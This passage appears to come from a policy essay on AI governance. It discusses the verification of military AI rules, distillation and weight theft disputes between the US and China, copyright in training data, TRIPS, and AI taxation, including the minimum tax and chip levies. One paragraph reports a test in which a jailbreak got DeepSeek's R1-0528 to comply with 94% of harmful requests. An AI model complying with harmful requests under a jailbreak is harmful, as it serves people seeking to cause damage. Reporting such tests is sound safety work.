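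If the two governments agreed on such a rule, a supplier could threaten to withhold chips from a state that broke it, but would have to detect the violation before acting on the threat. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for an operator's approval before it fires, because the same drone can do either depending on a software setting. Even a video of an officer approving every strike would prove little if the officer had only two seconds to look at each target.

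Counting chips does not help much, because military AI can run on so few of them. Consider DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each piece of text. Running a model takes about two operations for each active parameter and piece of text. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If those chips worked at 40% of their maximum speed, they could process:

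16 × 0.4 × 990 trillion ÷ (2 × 37 billion) ≈ 86,000 pieces of text a second

Memory limits would make the actual speed much lower than this figure, but even a tenth of it would be faster than a large military staff could read or write. A headquarters could run an AI planning system on hardware that fits in a cupboard and that even the strictest proposed treaty would not cover. The software that recognises targets on board a drone needs even less computing power and can run on processors like those in cars and phones. Too many companies make such processors for any government to control them.

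Armed forces would also be the last to run short of compute. Suppose that China's military needed 5% of the country's compute and the United States took away 42% of the total, as it perhaps could in 2027. The military would then need about 9% of what was left, which the government could take from companies. Withholding chips would therefore punish Chinese app developers for the military's actions. That might still influence the Chinese government, which cares about the economy, but the military would keep its systems in the meantime.

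The rules suppliers have written so far do not set military standards. The January 2026 conditions call for Chinese buyers to promise not to use H200s for any military purpose, but include no rules for how an army should behave if it has the chips anyway. Governments also usually exempt their own forces from AI rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover national defence.

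The largest difficulty is that the United States, which has the most control over the supply chain, also has one of the strongest armies. A common standard would have to bind American forces too, and no foreign government could easily withhold AI from them. Anthropic, an American company, tried something similar in early 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic could keep its own models out of such weapons but could not set a standard for the armed forces.

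Suppliers have more influence over countries that buy their weapons abroad. The United States could refuse to export armed drones unless a person has to approve the target, and write the same condition into the software licence. The buyer might remove the approval step later, but would risk losing spare parts and updates. This would work only if other exporters did the same, including China, which sells armed drones to many countries. An agreement between the two countries on what they export would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which rivals agreed on conditions for sales to third countries.

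A military standard between the United States and China would have to rest on each side's own interest in keeping it. That interest is strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for drones, because a drone that needs no operator can keep fighting when an enemy jams its communications. The planned memorandum on crisis communication would be easier to verify than the pledge, because each side will know whether the other answered its call but cannot see whether a human approved the other's last strike.

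## Intellectual property and taxation

Suppliers struggle to enforce military standards because they cannot see what an army does with its software. Commercial activity leaves more evidence because companies sign contracts and keep accounts. Governments have traded market access for common intellectual property rules before, in the 1994 TRIPS agreement.

Intellectual property disputes in AI are of three kinds: thieves copy a developer's models or trade secrets, rivals train their own models on its models' outputs, and the developer trains on other people's books, pictures and code.

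### Stolen weights and trade secrets

A trained model is easy to move. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a one-terabyte disk. A thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

States agree more about theft than about the other two disputes. American and Chinese law both forbid stealing trade secrets, and TRIPS requires World Trade Organization (WTO) members to protect them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese companies.

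Spying by governments is harder to deal with. In 2015, after American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama each promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Hacking by Chinese groups fell sharply, although the security company FireEye found that the decline had begun a year before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The threat of sanctions probably helped to secure the promise but did not make it last.

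Withholding chips is only a partial remedy for stolen weights. A thief needs chips to run the model, so a shortage limits how many copies can run at once. But no supplier can take the weights back, and a few copies may be enough for an intelligence agency. Preventing the theft is better. Amodei wants the law to make frontier developers test their own defences regularly and work with the government against the most capable attackers. Supplier governments could extend such a standard abroad by licensing chips only to data centres that meet it.

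### Training on a rival's outputs

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, or training models on the outputs of stronger ones (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies believe these Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around American bans on Chinese users by going through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide the user's identity, and by sharing premium subscriptions across whole teams.

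Some of the agencies' details look wrong. They date DeepSeek's use of GPT-5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These apparent errors give other governments a reason to ask for the evidence, though they do not clear the companies.

Price is no obstacle to distillation. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of a model's output would cost $150,000. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on more than a thousand times as much text, but a model can learn far more per word from a strong model's worked answers than from ordinary web pages.

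Developers have weak legal remedies against distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it a "legitimate and useful technique" but object to companies doing it secretly, at scale and against developers' terms of use. American copyright law protects human authors, so a developer can rarely claim copyright in what its model writes. It can sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit is of little use against a company in China that bought access through a reseller.

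China's commerce ministry said that the US distillation accusations had no legal basis and that American companies distil models too, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

Withholding access to models has worked badly so far. Washington's order in June shut allied governments out of Anthropic's Fable 5, yet the agencies say Moonshot obtained enough of that model's output to help train Kimi K3. Withholding chips is more effective, because a company still needs compute to train on the answers it has collected. But chip controls also make distillation more attractive, since a developer short of chips gains more from copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Washington has to both tighten chip controls and stop distillation, and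 that doing so could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, because its rivals are distilling the models it sells.

Distillation also matters for safety, because a distilled model may gain a rival's capabilities without its safeguards. In an American government test that Anthropic cites, a well-known jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 model to comply with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test does not show that distillation caused the difference.

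But some defences could hinder safety research. The three agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A foreign safety institute that sends thousands of automated questions from a new account looks much like a distiller. If the model gave it worse answers, its test results would be wrong and it might never know. Developers could avoid this by registering trusted testers. The agencies also want companies and allied governments to share information about suspicious accounts, which would be a useful form of coordination that does not depend on chips.

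### Copyright in training data

American developers are more often the accused than the accusers in copyright disputes. Countries differ on whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted works. A 2018 Japanese law allows training without permission in most cases. The EU lets copyright owners opt out of commercial training. American judges decide case by case whether training counts as "fair use". In June 2025, two of them sided with Anthropic and Meta over training on books, though Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated copies.

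Courts also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that an image generator did not store the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and treated the memorisation as copying.

Control of chips offers authors no obvious remedy. The United States has the most control, but it is also home to most of the leading developers and is unlikely to withhold chips from them to protect foreign authors. The EU instead relies on access to its market. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting European copyright law, including opt-outs. The EU intends this requirement to apply wherever the training took place, so that a developer can't avoid it by training in Japan while still selling to European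 customers.

The copyright dispute weakens Washington's position on distillation because companies that trained on other people's work without permission now object when others train on their models' outputs. The cases differ, since a model's users accept terms that forbid distillation, while many authors never had a contract with the developer. Still, an international rule against all unauthorised training would hurt American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, so American negotiators would need a much narrower rule.

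### What TRIPS won and what it cost

TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, is the best evidence that states can win agreement on common rules by linking them to another issue. In the 1980s the United States wanted other countries to enforce patents and copyrights more strictly, and it punished some that refused. In 1988, for example, it put 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines.

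Negotiators then made TRIPS part of the package that created the WTO. A country that wanted secure access to other members' markets had to accept the whole package, including patents that last at least 20 years and protection for trade secrets. If a member lost a case for breaking the rules, the WTO could authorise the winner to raise tariffs against it. Poorer countries that disliked TRIPS mostly accepted it because they wanted to sell clothing and farm goods.

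China took on the same duties when it joined the WTO in 2001. It rewrote its laws and later set up special courts for intellectual property. But the United States continued to complain about theft, and in 2018 it imposed tariffs in response. Trade access changed China's laws much faster than it changed the conduct of Chinese companies and officials. China's membership also made it harder for the United States to threaten China's access to the American market without breaking WTO rules.

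Poorer countries bore much of the cost of TRIPS, most painfully for medicines. The World Bank estimated early on that American patent owners gained about $19 billion a year, while most developing countries it studied paid out more than they gained. Until 2005 India did not grant patents on medicines themselves, so its companies could make cheap copies. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year of HIV treatment for about $350, when the patented drugs cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. From 2005 TRIPS required India to grant such patents on new drugs. WTO members had softened the rules in 2001 by confirming that governments could override patents to protect public health, and the poorest countries have until 2034 to comply with most of the agreement.

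Chips are a weaker tool for this kind of bargain than market access, which nobody can smuggle and almost every country wanted. But the supplier governments could use chips to enforce a narrower requirement, that cloud companies buying advanced chips check who their customers are. This would help catch thieves who rent compute to run stolen models. Countries with few developers of their own would be paying mainly to protect American companies, as they did with medicines, and would have good reason to ask for cheaper access to models in return.

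### Why AI profits and data centres can move

Taxation may matter more as AI replaces workers. Amodei suggests that if many people permanently lose their jobs, their incomes could be supported through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. A government can do this only if the companies and their profits stay where it can tax them.

AI developers can easily shift profits abroad without moving their operations. A Californian developer can sell the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then collects payments from customers around the world. Tax authorities expect companies in the same group to charge each other market prices, but a market price is hard to find for a model that nobody else sells.

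Data centres are less mobile, but a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and a good connection. A company that has built a data centre will probably stay for some years, but it has to replace the chips after perhaps five, and it can put the new ones in another country.

Governments know this and compete for investment. An OECD review of 92 jurisdictions found that in 2025 governments introduced relatively few measures to raise revenue and kept offering tax incentives (described in Nordqvist 2026, *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow*). One country's tax changes also affect others, because multinational companies respond across all the countries where they operate. Economists have traced these effects after the American tax cuts of 2017 (reported in Speck 2026, *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*).

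### A tax on compute

Suppose five similar countries hold all the advanced chips, and each has 100 data centres. Moving a data centre's work to a neighbouring country would raise its operator's annual costs, because of worse connections or more expensive power. The increase varies by operator, spread evenly from close to zero to $20 million.

Country A then introduces a tax of $10 million a year on each data centre. Half of the operators can move for less than that, so they leave, and A collects $500 million instead of the $1 billion it might have expected. Changing the rate does not help, because A would collect only $375 million at either $5 million or $15 million.

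If all five countries introduce the same tax, nobody gains by moving. Suppose that the extra cost makes operators close 5 of every 100 data centres. Each country then collects $950 million. But A can now do better by cutting its tax to $8 million, because a tenth of its neighbours' data centres would move there:

| Policy | Data centres in A | A's revenue | Revenue of each neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
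| Only A taxes, at $10 million | 50 | $500 million | 0 |
| All five tax at $10 million | 95 | $950 million | $950 million |
| A cuts its tax to $8 million | 133 | $1,064 million | $855 million |

A gains $114 million and each neighbour loses $95 million. The neighbours would probably cut their taxes too, and the agreement would unravel.

Control of the supply chain could help enforce such an agreement. The other members could refuse to license new chips for a country that undercut them, much like the penalty in a climate club. They could also tax each chip when it leaves the factory, so that data centre operators could not avoid the tax by moving. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so the tax would be easy to collect. But the money would go to the countries that make the chips, and those that host the data centres would get nothing unless the suppliers agreed to share it.

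### The 15% minimum tax

Governments already have an agreement to limit tax competition, though it covers profits in general and not compute specifically. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the negotiations. More than 135 countries joined in 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Under the agreement, a multinational with revenue above €750 million is supposed to pay at least 15% tax on its profits in every country where it operates.

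Suppose an AI company earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $50 million there, which is $100 million less than the 15% global minimum tax requires. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains the three rules for collecting the difference. The low-tax country can collect it through a local top-up tax. If it does not, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. This last rule removes much of the reason to stay out, because a country that refuses to apply the minimum mostly gives the revenue to other countries.

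President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025. Republicans in Congress then proposed "section 899", a retaliatory tax aimed at countries whose taxes they considered unfair. On 28 June the G7 (2025) announced an understanding that would exempt groups with an American parent from the second and third rules, on both their domestic and foreign profits. The G7 called the removal of section 899 from a US budget bill "crucial" to the deal.

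The wider negotiating group of 147 countries and jurisdictions approved the exemption in January 2026, as part of a package that the OECD announced in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The exemption applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026). Other countries could qualify if they met the conditions, but the OECD's list included only the United States when it was published.

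American companies still have to pay local top-up taxes. In the example, a Japanese company and an American one would both owe the $100 million if the low-tax country had such a tax. If it did not, the Japanese company would owe the money to Japan, while the American one would owe only what American law requires. The United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits pools them across countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

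Many countries, including the UK, Japan and much of the EU, have local top-up taxes. Ireland, where many American technology companies book profits, expects its tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). So the minimum tax still works when companies book profits in a country that chooses to collect it.

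People disagree about how much damage the exemption did. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* called it a historic victory for American sovereignty. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026), argued that Congress now has to keep its tax rules largely unchanged or risk losing the exemption. Zorka Milin, who campaigns for corporate transparency, told the International Bar Association that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. Governments plan to review the package's effects by 2029, according to EY (2026). If companies have moved their headquarters to the United States by then, other governments may want to renegotiate the deal.

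### Digital services taxes and the tariff threat

Some governments tax the sales that large technology companies make to their residents. Companies can't easily avoid these digital services taxes by moving profits, because the customers stay where they are. Most of these taxes cover online advertising, marketplaces and social media, so they would apply to an AI company that sold advertising but not to one that sold only subscriptions. A government could extend its tax to subscriptions, but American companies would pay most of it.

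The United States has pressed countries hard to drop these taxes. Canada's tax was expected to raise C$5.9 billion over five years, according to The Edition's *G7 agrees to exempt US multinationals from global minimum tax* (2025). Canada withdrew it in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, to help its trade talks with the United States, according to EY's *G7 releases statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two)*.

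On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying the tariff would override existing trade deals. Roughly half of the OECD's European members have proposed, announced or introduced such a tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

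There is no sign that he had carried out the threat by early December, and he might struggle to do so quickly. The Supreme Court struck down his broadest tariffs in February. In July his administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act for new tariffs on 60 economies over forced labour (闫, 2026, *US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations*). That law allows tariffs on countries that discriminate against American companies, but only after an investigation.

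Negotiations on a common approach continue slowly. In late October, countries asked the OECD for a plan to keep working on digital economy taxes, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Other governments are negotiating a tax convention at the UN. At talks in Nairobi in early December, African countries wanted stronger duties to act against harmful tax practices, but several European countries resisted, according to the campaign group Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention*. The United States walked out of the UN talks in February 2025.

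### Washington's share of chip sales

The United States has also shown that a government can tax AI at a chokepoint. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and it raised the share to 25% when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government has since January 2026 charged the 25% as an import tariff when chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

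Under the arrangement, the US government would receive about $5.6 billion if Chinese companies bought all of the roughly 750,000 H200s that Washington had cleared by May, at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Chinese companies have ordered very few, so by late 2026 the government can have collected only a small part of that $5.6 billion. Other supplier countries get no share, including Taiwan, which makes the chips, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory. One percent of the possible total would be more than twice what Britain put into the Alignment Project at its launch, but Washington has not offered any of the money for joint safety research.

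Since 2025 the United States has mostly used its power to escape common tax rules or to collect money for itself. It won an exemption from the minimum tax, pressed other countries to give up digital services taxes, and kept the proceeds of its chip levy. But it won these tax concessions by threatening tariffs and retaliatory taxes rather than by withholding chips, so they show the power of its market more than its control of the supply chain.

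American policy could also change again. The economist Kimberly Clausing proposes bringing US corporate taxes closer to international efforts in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*. The Biden administration pressed other governments to adopt the 15% minimum tax in 2021, more than a year before it imposed broad controls on chip exports to China, but Congress never passed the tax into American law.
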